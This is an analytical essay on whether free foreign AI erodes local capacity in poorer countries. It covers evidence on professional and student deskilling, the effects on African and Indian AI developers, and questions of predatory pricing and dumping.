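Most of the AI in these trials assisted a professional or worked under one's supervision. A language model that can advise a nurse can often advise the patient directly, though, and the switch may need little more than a new app. FarmerChat began as a tool for extension agents, but the users in the Kenyan survey were farmers asking their own questions, and only 7% had first heard of the app from an extension agent. A study of the original version could have correctly found that it complemented agents, but that finding would not have applied to the version farmers now use.

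Penda's software has also taken on a larger role, though a clinical officer still makes the decisions. Its early system used fixed decision trees to give reminders about common conditions. AI Consult reads the officer's notes throughout the visit and comments unprompted. In the randomised trial, experts reviewed 1,000 cases in which the tool had raised its most serious alert, and rated its advice as mostly or definitely safe and appropriate in 92% of them. Officers fully followed the advice in only about 20% of cases, and the experts thought the officers' decision about whether to follow it was justified in 28%. A manager could reasonably conclude that officers should follow the tool's advice more often, and one under pressure to cut costs might ask which visits need an officer at all.

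The trial doesn't support that step. The tool depended on notes from someone who had examined the patient, and about 4% of its serious alerts contained advice that the experts considered at least somewhat unsafe or inappropriate. But the remaining obstacles differ between professions. A maths tutor, for example, doesn't need to physically examine anyone. De Simone and colleagues cite a study in Ghana in which pupils used an AI tutor alone on a phone for an hour a week and gained 0.36 standard deviations in maths. In Nigeria, teachers supervised every session, and the researchers believe their guidance mattered. Since no Nigerian pupils used the chatbot without a teacher, the trial didn't measure how much difference the teachers made. An official who wanted to reduce the cost per pupil would have a reason to find out, because supervision cost money and the chatbot was free.

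Keeping a person in the process may not prevent replacement if that person can do little to check or add to the AI's answer. Krishna found that extension officers were certifying AI advice they couldn't verify, which made farmers trust the advice less. Such an officer still has a job and would count as local capacity in a staff survey. But if the officer only passes on the software's advice, a government short of money could cut the post and farmers would receive the same advice.

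## Whether professionals and students lose skills by relying on AI

People can lose skills by relying on AI even where nobody loses a job, and this deskilling can take three forms. Professionals can lose a skill they already had, as when a doctor reads X-rays less well after years of letting software mark the tumours. Trainees may never acquire the skill because they have used the software since their first day. And an organisation can lose the ability to check its own work even if none of its staff gets any worse, for instance when the only two people who understood its records retire and the software makes replacing them seem unnecessary.

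### Doctors working without the software

The best-known evidence that professionals lose a practised skill after using AI comes from Poland. In a colonoscopy, a doctor passes a camera through the bowel and looks for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. At the end of 2021, four Polish centres began using AI software that marks suspicious growths on the screen, though doctors still did many examinations without it. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) compared these unaided examinations with those from the three months before the software arrived. Doctors had found adenomas in 28.4% of 795 patients before the software was introduced, but found them in only 22.4% of 648 patients examined without it afterwards. The 19 doctors had an average of nearly 28 years' experience.

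This observational study compared two periods, so other changes that winter could explain the fall. In January 2022 Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme, the centres took more patients from their waiting lists, and the number of examinations nearly doubled. Busier doctors may have looked less carefully, and the researchers had no record of how long each inspection took. The fall was also largest in the two centres that had started with the highest detection rates, which may partly be because those earlier rates were high by chance. The decline remained after the researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex.

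It is harder to explain why detection was 25.3% when the software was running, below the 28.4% that the doctors had managed before they had it, because an earlier trial had found that this product raised detection by about a fifth. The later patients may have had fewer adenomas. Budzyń and colleagues suggest instead that such trials overstate the software's benefit because they compare it with doctors whose unaided detection has already declined. The number of advanced adenomas per examination didn't change, so any growths the doctors missed were probably the less dangerous ones.

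Three months is also a short time to lose a skill built over decades. Budzyń and colleagues suppose that the doctors became less motivated and less focused when the software was off. If so, the doctors had lost a habit of attention that might return within weeks, and "deskilling" may be too strong a word.

A longer study, *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (Okumura, Kudo and colleagues, 2025), found no decline. It analysed 4,712 colonoscopies over three years at a centre where half the rooms had detection software. In the rooms without it, doctors who had been good at finding adenomas got better, and the weaker ones stayed about the same. This study was observational too. An editorial about it, *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, points out that it covered a single centre, included no beginners and had developers of such software on the research team.

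Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, searched four medical databases and found direct evidence of lost clinical skill only in the Polish study. The search found no eligible studies from Latin America. Any claim about whether nurses or clinical officers in poor countries lose skills by using a chatbot is therefore a guess based on evidence from a few colonoscopy clinics, where the software marks images and doesn't give advice.

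### Pupils who practise with a chatbot

There is better evidence that learners can fail to acquire a skill, because researchers can randomise pupils and test them the same day. *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment of this kind with nearly 1,000 high-school pupils in Turkey. The pupils practised maths problems on a topic they had covered in class, then took an exam on it without help. During practice, some had GPT Base, which worked much like ChatGPT, some had a modified version called GPT Tutor, and the rest had only their notes and textbook.

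Pupils with GPT Base scored 48% higher than the textbook group in practice but 17% lower in the exam. They had used the chatbot as a "crutch". GPT Tutor drew on teachers' input and, as Knowledge at Wharton explains, guided pupils with hints instead of simply giving them answers. Its users scored 127% higher than the textbook group in practice. These safeguards removed most of the loss in the exam, but GPT Tutor's users still learned little or no more than pupils with a textbook.

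The trial shows that pupils learned less from a revision session, but it doesn't show that they forgot what they already knew or were still behind a year later. Later research on older students has also found large gains in assisted work but little gain in learning. In *Supporting or Replacing Students' Reasoning?* (2026), students on a mathematical proof course who got access to an AI chatbot earlier scored higher on homework but not significantly higher in the exam. Heavier users did worse in the exam, but the chatbot may not be the cause, because students with less confidence in their ability used it more.

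The trials in African schools are more encouraging. According to De Simone and colleagues, the Nigerian pupils who practised English with a chatbot took their final test with pen and paper, so their higher scores reflect what they could do without it. *Teaching with Gemini* (2026) reports a randomised trial that Google and the organisation Fab AI ran with 1,763 pupils in 12 schools in Sierra Leone. For eight weeks, teachers in half the classrooms used Guided Learning, a version of Google's Gemini designed mainly to ask questions rather than answer them, in two of their four weekly maths lessons. An outside firm wrote and ran the tests. Pupils in the Guided Learning classrooms gained 0.26 standard deviations more than the others, enough to move an average pupil ahead of about 60% of the class, although the margin of error means the difference could be anywhere from almost nothing to about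 0.49.

Assuming that the pupils sat the test without Gemini, as the comparison classes must have done, they had learned more maths rather than just relying on the tool to do it. The results may differ from those for GPT Base because the tool gave direct solutions in only 2% of its messages, pupils worked in pairs, and a teacher opened each lesson and led a discussion afterwards. The gains went mostly to pupils who were already good at maths. If the reported pattern is steady across the class, a pupil one standard deviation below average gained only about 0.06, while a pupil one standard deviation above gained about 0.45.

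Teachers can rely on AI as much as pupils do. Sungu, Lira and Duckworth, in *Generative AI Can Harm Teaching*, gave an AI support tool to randomly chosen teachers in a chain of Turkish schools, and their pupils' interest and enjoyment fell by 0.11 standard deviations. Sungu told FutureEd that teachers were probably using AI to produce lesson plans and homework with very little input. In the Sierra Leone trial, by contrast, teachers told researchers that Gemini had shown them new ways to explain familiar topics. Neither trial tested how well the teachers taught once they no longer had the tool. Donors who give teachers free AI licences, as in Rwanda, would need that evidence to know whether teachers lose or gain skill.

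### How juniors become seniors

Professions train people largely by giving them easy work first. A junior radiologist might read 40 chest X-rays a day, of which 36 are normal or show something obvious. By reading those 36, the junior learns what a healthy lung looks like and can later spot an unusual one more easily. If software reports the 36 and a senior colleague takes the other four, the hospital gets its reports sooner, but the junior learns very little. When the hospital needs a new senior some years later, it has nobody ready for the job.

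Skill loss is hard to see because its effects are delayed. Suppose a country trains 100 clinical officers a year, 60 of them become good enough after eight years to supervise others, and they then work for another 25 years. The country will have 1,500 supervisors. If poorer practice cuts the 60 to 45 while the country still trains 100 officers a year, the number of supervisors won't change for eight years. Ten years after that, there will be 150 fewer, and the number will keep falling until it reaches 1,125.

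Evidence supports parts of this argument. AI can take over a lot of routine work. In a large Swedish trial of breast screening that Sánchez reviews, it cut the number of scans radiologists had to read by 44%, while the cancers they found rose from 5.0 to 6.4 per 1,000 women. The Turkish maths trial shows that people who let a tool do their practice can learn less from it. The rest of the argument is untested, because chatbots are too new for anyone to have gone from trainee to senior professional with one. Rohde (2026) sets out the fullest version in *Short-Term Gain, Long-Term Fragility*, which is mostly about software companies. Rohde argues that managers hire fewer beginners because AI output looks like the work of skilled staff, and that the firm finds out what it has lost when something breaks. Rohde describes the paper as a conceptual synthesis and offers no new data.

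Some evidence suggests that AI can instead help people build skills. In *Artificial intelligence-based expert trajectory guidance*, trainee surgeons practised stitching kidney wounds on a training model while AI showed them the path an expert's hands would take. They did better than other trainees even in tests without the guidance. They may have learned because they still made every stitch themselves.

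In low-income countries, relying on AI could either weaken skills or build them. Junior staff there often have far too many simple cases and no senior colleague to learn from, so a tool that handled some of the cases, or commented on all of them, might improve their training. The Kenyan clinical officers described earlier still examined every patient, so they didn't lose practice by seeing fewer cases. AI Consult was designed as a safety net that, according to *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*, activates only when needed. The officers might still stop thinking diagnoses through if they come to expect a warning whenever they are wrong, and the trials didn't test how they performed once the tool was taken away.

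### Whether anyone can still check the AI

Experience seems to help people notice when AI is wrong. Sánchez describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists read mammograms alongside suggestions they believed came from an AI. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of scans that inexperienced readers rated correctly fell from 80% to 20%. For very experienced readers, it fell from 82% to 46%. The researchers made the suggestions wrong far more often than those of real products, so the size of the drop is a poor guide to ordinary practice. But if experienced readers resist bad advice better, a hospital where radiologists no longer gain that experience will catch fewer mistakes.

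Even skilled people are poor at checking AI's advice. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a trial in Pakistan in which 44 doctors who had taken a 20-hour course on using AI worked through six written cases. They could consult ChatGPT's recommendations. For half the doctors, the researchers had put serious errors into three of the six recommendations, and those doctors' reasoning scores were 14 percentage points lower than the other doctors'. As far as anyone knows, these doctors hadn't lost skills by relying on AI, so the trial suggests that having qualified staff check an AI tool's output is a weaker safeguard than it sounds.

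Even a good clinician can't detect some AI failures alone, because clinicians see alerts one patient at a time. Hundreds of American hospitals used a program that warned of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. An outside study of 38,455 hospital stays found that it missed two-thirds of cases. Measuring how many cases a tool misses takes good records and people who can analyse them, and a health ministry that receives a tool free still has to pay for both. The hospitals hadn't lost the ability to do this by using AI, since nobody had independently checked the program before they adopted it. No study described here has followed an organisation as it lost the ability to check its tools, so this form of deskilling is plausible but unproven.

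### When a lost skill matters less

Some skills aren't worth keeping. Few people mind that shop assistants can no longer add up a long bill in their heads. Sánchez reports a trial in which doctors scored 74% on written cases without GPT-4 and 76% with it, while GPT-4 alone scored 92%. Models have improved a lot since then. If software can diagnose from a written summary better than doctors can, a country may lose little when its doctors get worse at that task.

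But someone had already questioned and examined the patients in those written cases. People may also need a skill to learn another one, to judge the tool's answers, or to keep working if the tool becomes unavailable. The reply therefore works best for narrow tasks that nothing else depends on, and badly for children learning to read and do arithmetic, because nearly everything they will learn later depends on those skills.

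Another reply is that much care and teaching in poor countries is so weak that there is little skill to lose. Anthropic cites an estimate that poor-quality care contributes to about 5 million deaths a year in low- and middle-income countries. If a health worker often chooses the wrong treatment, a tool that prevents some errors is worth having even if the worker's judgement gets slightly worse. This is a strong answer to the worry about fading skills but a poor one to the worry about trainees, since a country with weak clinics needs its next generation of staff to be much better than the present one.

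### Designs meant to preserve learning

Developers acknowledge the problem. Microsoft's review of the evidence, *Learning outcomes with GenAI in the classroom* (2025), found that general-purpose chatbots without safeguards can harm critical thinking. Anthropic says it shares educators' concerns about "cognitive offloading and skill erosion"; cognitive offloading means handing part of one's thinking to a tool. It says it prioritizes research on when AI tutoring helps, changes to its models and products that discourage offloading, and deployments that keep teachers involved. It also offers universities a "learning mode" that behaves more like a tutor. Anthropic gives no figures on whether these measures work.

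*Measuring the impact of learning with AI in Sierra Leone and beyond* (Ghahramani, 2026), published by Google, reports that the share of pupils' questions that simply sought a solution fell from 25% in the first week to 10% in the last. That is a sign of better habits, though the pupils had a teacher in the room and used a tool that rarely gave solutions.

AI tutors that withhold answers prevent some harm but don't guarantee learning. *Adaptive Scaffolding Needs Contingency* (2026) describes a programming study in which an ordinary assistant and a tutor that refused to write code both raised students' scores on the task, but neither increased how much they learned. *One Click Away* reports a two-year trial in 18 Tennessee schools of Khanmigo, an AI tutor set to coach pupils rather than give them answers. Pupils made small gains in maths, similar to those from the same practice website without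 AI, perhaps because few of them had a real mathematical conversation with Khanmigo.

A tool designed to protect learning also works only while people use it. The Turkish pupils couldn't swap GPT Tutor for GPT Base when they got tired of hints, but a pupil at home with a phone can open any free chatbot and ask for the answer. Schools can partly address this by setting tests without devices.

*Rethinking AI in clinical decision support* proposes that clinicians regularly handle some cases with the AI off, which would keep them in practice and show whether their skills were declining. But the patients in those cases would go without the tool's warnings, which could harm them where the clinicians are weak and the tool is good. A clinic might do better to use past or invented cases, or to have clinicians write down a diagnosis before seeing the AI's advice.

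## What free foreign AI does to local AI developers

A country's local capacity includes firms that develop AI as well as the nurses and teachers who use it. A free foreign model can ruin firms that compete with it and help others get started by giving them technology to build on. Suppose one company in Accra sells translations between English and Twi, a major Ghanaian language, and another gives traders tomato prices by phone. If a free foreign model can translate Twi, the translation company loses customers, while the price service can add Twi without paying a translator.

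The effect of free foreign AI on a local developer depends on whether the firm sells what the model already does or something built on it. It also depends partly on how the foreign company gives the model away. If people can download the model and the licence allows commercial use, a local firm can adapt it, run it on its own computers and sell the result. A free chatbot subscription is much less useful to developers because it doesn't let a firm run the model inside its own product, and it can still take customers from a firm that sells similar help.

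The effect on local developers can also change over time. A company that adapts an English-language model to Twi is selling a product built on that model, but the model becomes a competitor once its next version works in Twi.

### Meta's translation model

In July 2022 Meta announced NLLB-200 (No Language Left Behind). Benamara (2022) reported in *Meta Announces the Launch of NLLB-200, a Language AI Model* that it was the first single model to translate across 200 languages, 55 of them African. Meta made the model open source and used what it had learned to improve translation on Facebook, Instagram and Wikipedia. According to Meta, widely used translation tools had until then supported fewer than 25 African languages, many of them badly.

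Hadgu, Azunre and Gebru (2023) argued in *Combating Harmful Hype in Natural Language Processing* that such announcements drew resources away from small African organisations. Funders who believe that Meta has solved translation see no need for a local company still working on it. Two of the three researchers had a stake in this. Asmelash Teka Hadgu co-founded Lesan, which translates Tigrinya and Amharic, and Paul Azunre belonged to GhanaNLP and founded Khaya, a translation service for Ghanaian languages.

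Most of their evidence concerns the quality of Meta's work. They could trace about half of the Amharic sentences in Meta's training data to a website. Eight sites supplied a fifth of those sentences. None of the eight publishes Amharic written by people, so the researchers inferred that the text was machine translation. They also found sentence pairs in Meta's test data that matched Google Translate's output word for word.

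They then tested a small version of Meta's model on Twi. The table gives BLEU scores, which run from 0 to 100 and measure how closely a machine's wording matches a human translation.

| System | English to Twi, everyday speech | English to Twi, news | Twi to English, everyday speech | Twi to English, news |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Khaya | 15.2 | 8.5 | 29.7 | 8.3 |
| Google Translate | 15.6 | 8.6 | 28.0 | 18.4 |
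| Meta's model (better of its two Twi settings) | 8.1 | 7.0 | 6.9 | 10.3 |

Meta's model did badly on everyday speech, which supports the complaint that Meta had oversold it. But Google Translate, which is also free, roughly matched Khaya in three of the four tests and scored more than twice as high in the fourth. Khaya would therefore have had a free foreign rival of about the same quality even if Meta had described its model more accurately. The everyday sentences came from a collection that Azunre had helped to build, which may have favoured Khaya.

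The evidence for lost funding is much weaker. Hadgu and colleagues give no figures and name no investor who turned down a local group. They state in their introduction that local organisations lose resources because of the hype, but in their conclusion they call reduced investment only "one potential outcome".

Free models could still plausibly crowd out local developers by changing what investors expect. An investor who reads that Meta's model handles Twi well could refuse to fund Khaya without testing either product, much as people in the Ghanaian trial shifted resources based on their expectations. This does more harm when the free model is poor, because the country loses the local firm's work and gets a bad replacement.

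In Lifeboat Foundation's *This company is building AI for African languages*, Hadgu also says investors ignore startups working on African languages because of the small market, a lack of political support and poor internet infrastructure. All three would have kept investment low even if Meta had released nothing. To separate the explanations, researchers could compare funding before and after July 2022 for groups working on the 55 African languages that Meta covered and groups working on similar languages that it left out.

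Lesan and Khaya have both survived. According to the MacArthur Foundation's *Building a more equitable AI design for underrepresented languages*, Khaya offers translation, transcription and text generation in more than 30 languages, and Lesan pays Tigrayans for their knowledge of different dialects. Both work with Timnit Gebru's research institute, DAIR, in a federation called Huniki, whose members share resources. The foundation writes that Lesan has outperformed Google's and Microsoft's translation systems, and that Huniki has attracted interest from investors. The foundation has given DAIR $2.25 million since 2023, so it has a reason to present this work favourably, and it gives no revenue or investment figures for either company. Hadgu also names Lelapa AI, a South African company that collects language data offline as well as online, among the small firms doing important work. These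 companies might have grown faster without Meta's model, so their survival doesn't rule out crowding out.

In a later talk, *Reclaiming Open Science in the Age of AI*, Hadgu accused Meta of taking from local developers as well as competing with them. Hadgu's group had published HornMT, a free dataset for testing translation in languages of the Horn of Africa, and Hadgu says Meta failed to credit it. Hadgu argues that big companies' releases set a standard that pushes local developers to publish their own data, which the companies then reuse. If so, local developers are supplying free data to their largest competitors.

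### Donors' money for African languages

Some large funders still saw a need for work on African languages after Meta's release. In February 2025, the Gates Foundation and other donors pledged $10 million for African-led work to bring African languages into AI models (Cheney, 2025, *Donors commit $10M to include African languages in AI models*). Zameer Brey of the Gates Foundation called this a starting point and estimated that about 40 languages would need $50 million over four years. The pledge came more than two years after Meta's release, so we can't tell from it whether local groups lost money in between.

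A later programme gave some of its grants to local companies. Microsoft's *LINGUA Africa Open Call* lists 26 projects that Microsoft chose with the Gates Foundation, Google's charitable arm and the Masakhane African Languages Hub. The projects cover more than 50 African languages, dialects and sign languages, and 21 of the 26 recipients have addresses in African countries. One is Digital Umuganda, the company that supplied speech software for the Rwandan study of medical advice. Its new project is an AI tutor in Kinyarwanda for community health workers. If the company would not have built the tutor without the grant, the grant is an example of crowding in.

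Much of this money pays for open datasets, and the rival-or-input test applies to free data too. Suppose Khaya has spent years collecting recordings of spoken Twi that nobody else has. If a donor then pays a university to publish a similar collection, Khaya loses its advantage, while a Ghanaian company that wants to build a voice service for clinics saves the cost of collecting its own recordings. Foreign companies can use the published recordings as well. Brey told Cheney that the foundation wants to create "a global good" for anyone who builds models. In the same article, Uyi Stewart of Data.org warned that without trained AI practitioners in Africa, big technology companies could become the main users of the data.

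In an interview with the AI Now Institute (2026), Chenai Chair, who leads the Masakhane hub, said that community groups had digitised their own languages when outsiders saw little value in the work. Now that companies want the data, Chair worries that those groups could be left out of decisions about it, sometimes because they can't afford the flight to a meeting or get a visa in time. The hub is one of Microsoft's partners, and Chair still favours working with outsiders, but wants them to build on existing local work instead of starting again.

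Donors can also create free rivals for companies that build on top of models. Another recipient on Microsoft's list, the Kenyan company AntuGrow, is working on a spoken farm advice service in Kiswahili and five other Kenyan languages. Kenyan farmers can already get spoken advice free from FarmerChat. AntuGrow sells a product built on a model, so a better free model should help it, but a better free FarmerChat could take its customers. The two may serve different farmers, since they don't necessarily cover the same languages or offer the same help. AntuGrow's project, for example, includes teaching farmers about credit.

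### African companies that build on Chinese models

The best examples of free models that developers can build on come from China. American companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic charge developers to use their leading models, while several Chinese companies let anyone download and modify theirs for free. Human Progress' *China's AI is surging across Africa*, quoting the *New York Times*, reports that thousands of African developers turned to Chinese models within a year.

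Sentai Simons, a Kenyan entrepreneur, runs JibuDocs, a product that turns paper legal records into searchable databases. Xinhua's *Chinese open-source AI helps African innovators cut costs, develop local solutions* (2026) reports that he adapted a Chinese model using about a million legal files and spent roughly $25,000 on development and maintenance. Simons says a commercial service such as Claude would have cost more than $1 million, and he calls the gap "the difference between having a business and not having a business". Both figures are his own, and Xinhua is a Chinese state news agency with an interest in presenting Chinese technology favorably. But the claim makes sense, because a company that runs a downloaded model on its own computers doesn't pay the model's developer for each page it processes.

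JibuDocs passes the test easily because it sells a searchable archive of legal records that no general model comes with. Curacel, a Nigerian company that processes insurance claims and detects fraud, is in a similar position. It uses models from the Chinese company Zhipu alongside Western ones, and told Xinhua that the Chinese models gave comparable results at lower cost for high-volume tasks such as extracting data from documents.

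Sunflower, a pair of language models from Sunbird AI in Uganda, is harder to classify. Developers can use it to give farmers weather forecasts and crop advice in their own languages. Akera, Ouma and colleagues (2025) explain in *Sunflower* that companies building the leading models add the most widely spoken languages first, which leaves gaps in a country with as many languages as Uganda. Sunbird AI therefore took Qwen 3, a free model from the Chinese company Alibaba, and trained it further for Ugandan languages. The result understood most of those languages better than any other model at the time. allAfrica's *Les modèles chinois bousculent les géants américains de l'IA sur le continent* (2026) reports that Sunbird AI had also tried models from Meta and Google. Ernest Mwebaze, a former Google researcher who worked on Sunflower, told Xinhua that Qwen was cheaper, handled Ugandan languages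 better and was easier to adapt.

Qwen is an input to Sunflower today rather than a competitor because Alibaba has not covered these languages as well as Sunbird AI has. If a future version of Qwen handles them equally well, Sunflower's developers will have to offer something more, such as better local advice. Sunflower is free and open, so it could take business from a Ugandan company that sells translation, though some of the work would then go to Sunbird AI, which is also Ugandan.

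Cheap AI models don't guarantee investment in the local companies that build on them. Lexi Novitske of the investment firm Norrsken22 says that African startups are building on Chinese models while American private capital retreats from the continent (McLeod, 2026, *Africa's start-ups are building on Chinese AI*). A fall in funding for African AI companies could therefore have nothing to do with free models. The companies also rely on foreign developers for new versions, as allAfrica notes, although they can keep running models they have already downloaded.

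### Free subscriptions in India

India is a useful case because several foreign companies began giving very large numbers of people there free AI subscriptions in 2025 that they normally charge for. The companies subsidise these services for commercial reasons, so they are not beneficial deployments. India is also a lower-middle-income country with a large technology industry, so what happens there may not happen in poorer countries.

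Airtel, India's second-largest telephone company, offered its 390 million users a free year of the paid version of Perplexity, an American AI search engine, according to Vision IAS's *How exclusive partnerships shape the AI landscape and competition* (2025). In October 2025 Google and Airtel's competitor Jio announced 18 free months of Google AI Pro. Bordoloi (2025), in *OpenAI, Google, Microsoft*, values the offer at ₹35,100, or ₹1,950 a month. OpenAI began offering a free year of ChatGPT Go, a cheaper plan, on 4 November 2025.

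An Indian company that sells a general chatbot to the public competes directly with free foreign AI, because it would have to persuade people to pay for something they can get free from Google. An Indian company that builds accounting software on a foreign model is safer, but free consumer subscriptions don't lower its costs, since it still pays to use the model in its product. Some of its customers may also start doing their accounts in ChatGPT. Free subscriptions therefore help local developers less than a free downloadable model would. They might still help indirectly if people who try AI free become more willing to pay for it, as Kenyan families did with mosquito nets.

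The clearest sign of displacement in India involves American companies. A Business Standard column reported that the Airtel deal made Perplexity the most downloaded app in Apple's store, ahead of ChatGPT and Google's Gemini. Downloads don't measure use, but this looks like the case in Frazer's model where a free good displaces imports.

In a Competition Commission of India survey of Indian startups, 22% reported a risk of predatory pricing and 32% a risk of price discrimination, according to Infinity Compliance's *Smaller AI startups echo Indian watchdog's anti-trust concerns*. These figures measure concern about what AI could do to markets, not how many firms have lost customers to free chatbots. In the same article, Srikanth V, a co-founder of the Indian company Fractal Analytics, said that startups often rent computing power from the largest cloud companies even when Indian suppliers are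 cheaper, because the big companies' software makes it easier to grow.

The commission has so far favoured advice over new prohibitions. Economic Laws Practice's *CCI publishes a market study on Artificial Intelligence and Competition* (2025) describes the commission's study, which was published before OpenAI's offer began. Its proposals include guidance to help companies audit themselves, workshops on competition law and better access to computing for startups. Rediff's *CCI Chairperson Flags AI Risks In Digital Markets* (2026) reports that in September 2026 the commission's chair, Ravneet Kaur, warned that AI could intensify anti-competitive behaviour such as discriminatory pricing and companies favouring their own products. Kaur also stressed the commission's role in fostering growth.

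The free periods have begun to end. ChatGPT Go renews at ₹399 a month unless the user cancels (Business Today, *ChatGPT Go, Gemini Pro, Perplexity Pro*, 2026). The earliest users reached that point in November 2026, so it is too soon to know how many will keep paying. Jio stopped offering Google AI Pro free to new users that same month (Chouhan, *Jio Discontinues Free Google AI Pro Subscription for New Users*, 2026). People who joined at the start should keep free access until about spring 2027.

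In August 2026, OpenAI announced another source of income in India, advertising to users of ChatGPT Go and the free version. It promised not to give advertisers access to users' chats or show ads beside sensitive topics such as health and politics, according to Gupta (2026), in *ChatGPT to run ads in India for users of Free, Go tiers*. Around the same time, OpenAI offered some people who tried to cancel ChatGPT Go three months at ₹99 a month. The offer could appear after users said that the price was a problem and that they would switch to Gemini, according to Kanchwala (2026), in *ChatGPT Go India Users Get Three Months For Just ₹99*. OpenAI was apparently willing to cut its price by three-quarters to avoid losing a customer to Google.

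### Whether free AI is predatory pricing or dumping

India's Competition Act defines predatory pricing as selling below cost "with a view to reduce competition or eliminate the competitors", and prohibits it only for companies that are already dominant. American courts also consider whether the seller is likely to recover its losses later, usually by raising prices once its competitors have gone.

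A free subscription easily meets the condition about cost, because a model always costs something to run, but it is less clear whether it meets the others. Suppose each user of a free plan costs the company ₹100 a month. A free year for four users costs ₹4,800. If one of the four stays and pays ₹399 a month, the company makes ₹299 a month and recovers the ₹4,800 in about 16 months. It can do this without driving anyone out of business, so the free year could be an ordinary way of finding customers. The offer looks more predatory if the company could recover its costs only after competitors had disappeared. OpenAI's ₹99 offer suggests that competition from Google was still holding prices down in 2026.

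When a telephone plan includes an AI subscription at no extra charge, a rival chatbot has to be free as well. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) explains an American test for bundled discounts using a dominant firm that sells two products for ₹100 each, or both for ₹150, and a smaller rival that sells only one of them. A customer who needs both pays the dominant firm only ₹50 more for the second product, so the rival must charge no more than ₹50. The discount may be unlawful if that ₹50 is below cost and the discount shuts the rival out.

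NLIU's *Material influence in the age of AI* (2026) points out that Airtel's customers don't have to accept Perplexity and can still use ChatGPT, Gemini or Bing. India's competition commission declined to act in an earlier case about taxi apps, partly because drivers and passengers could use more than one app. By that reasoning, Airtel's offer does little to shut out competitors. But the alternatives the paper lists are all American. Customers could have plenty of choice, and the law could be satisfied, in a country with no AI developers of its own. ProMarket argues more broadly that a focus on consumers' welfare can make harmful behaviour by dominant platforms look lawful.

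Beneficial deployments fit the definition of predatory pricing even less well. Anthropic's gift of Claude to Rwandan teachers is below cost, but nothing suggests Anthropic is trying to eliminate a Rwandan competitor. The gift could still crowd out a local company, whatever Anthropic's motive.

Under World Trade Organization rules, a company dumps a product when it exports it for less than its normal value, usually the price it charges at home. The importing country may impose a duty if the dumping causes or threatens material injury to a domestic industry, or materially slows the establishment of one. That last condition covers something close to crowding out through lost investment.

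Models that anyone can download free, such as Qwen and NLLB-200, don't meet the definition of dumping because they cost the same at home as abroad. Google AI Pro and Claude Pro come closer, since Americans pay for subscriptions that Jio's customers and Rwandan teachers received free. An importing country would still have to show that the free subscriptions had harmed its own industry or slowed the creation of one. More fundamentally, the anti-dumping rules cover goods, and an AI subscription is a service.

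A government could instead tax or restrict foreign AI under its own laws. A restriction on consumer subscriptions might help a local chatbot company, but one on all foreign models would also take Qwen away from Sunflower and raise costs for firms like JibuDocs. The case for either measure depends on whether the local industry is worth protecting while it learns, and on what the country would lose if that industry never developed.

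## When the loss of local capacity is a real loss

A country can lose translators, tutors or software firms to free AI and still be better off. Economists expect this in ordinary trade because of comparative advantage, the principle that a country gains by importing what costs less abroad and using its own people for the work they do relatively best. Suppose a free AI service replaces a translator in Kigali who produces $100 worth of translation a day, and the translator finds a job producing $60 worth of something else. The country still has its $100 of translation, plus $60 of other work. The translator earns $40 less, but the clients save $100. Even if the translator never worked again, the clients' savings would match the lost income.

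John Stuart Mill used similar reasoning against taxes on imports in his nineteenth-century book *The Principles of Political Economy*. A country pays for its imports by producing something else, so Mill thought the real choice was "between employing one class and another of our own people". His argument applies less directly to a gift, because nobody in Rwanda has to produce anything to pay for free AI. New work has to come from how the clients use the money they save, and it may not suit a translator.

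In *Sending Clothing to Africa*, the blogger Jeff Kaufman (2012) applied the objection to used clothes. Kaufman had read Frazer's estimates of the harm to African garment makers and at first saw the trade as rich countries dumping their surplus. Kaufman later decided it was ordinary trade, because the people who wear the clothes pay to ship something that would otherwise go to waste. Kaufman called making clothes that would be cheaper to import "a jobs-for-jobs-sake employment strategy". Kaufman treated surplus food as the exception, because rich countries' farmers could not profitably sell it in Africa without a subsidy.

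Free AI is also subsidized, so its price doesn't reflect what it costs to provide. But that cost can be very low too. In the Rwandan study described earlier, a model's answer cost a tiny fraction of a nurse's. Even if the ministry had to pay the model's full cost, nurses would still be the more expensive way to answer routine questions. Kaufman's exception therefore protects local professionals less than it seems to.

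Losing local work makes the country poorer only if the benefits not reflected in the work's price are worth more than what the country gains. In the translator's case, those benefits would have to be worth more than $60 a day.

### What the price of local work can leave out

One such benefit comes from learning by doing, in which producers get better or cheaper with practice. A local company that transcribes court hearings might lose money on its first hundred and make a profit by its thousandth. This doesn't always justify public help, because the owners could accept early losses for later profits. But they may be unable to borrow enough to survive that long, or other people may get most of the benefit. Henry Sidgwick, in *The Principles of Political Economy*, a later book with the same title as Mill's, pointed out that a new industry can repay the nation for its initial cost without ever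 repaying the investors.

Free AI causes a real loss of local capacity if it takes over work that would have taught people something of lasting use. Translating routine letters probably taught translators little that they will need in future. But a company that collects and corrects recordings of Kinyarwanda medical conversations could learn things that help it build better tools, even when a stronger foreign model is available.

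Knowledge can also spread from one employer to another. Suppose a software company in Kampala trains ten engineers, and two later leave for a hospital and two for a bank. The company paid for all the training, but the hospital and the bank get part of the benefit. Korinek and Stiglitz (2021) argue in *Artificial Intelligence, Globalization, and Strategies for Economic Development* that firms ignore such effects on others when they choose technology, so the market's choice may not be the best one for the country.

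Free AI reduces this benefit only if it stops engineers from getting the experience. That happens when a company closes because its customers have free subscriptions. A company that adapts a downloaded model still trains engineers, and may train better ones. The country also loses more if little knowledge arrives from abroad to replace what its own firms would have taught. Korinek and Stiglitz think this is likely with AI, because private companies hold much of the most advanced knowledge. Chinese companies' downloadable models reduce the problem, though a model's users don't necessarily learn how its developers made it.

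The price of a radiologist's report also doesn't reflect the value of that work in training future radiologists. Losing this training matters if the country will still need radiologists by the time today's students would have qualified, and if nobody creates another way to teach them. Having fewer radiologists is no loss if AI can soon do the whole job safely, but it could be a very large one if hospitals still need people to handle unusual cases or check the software.

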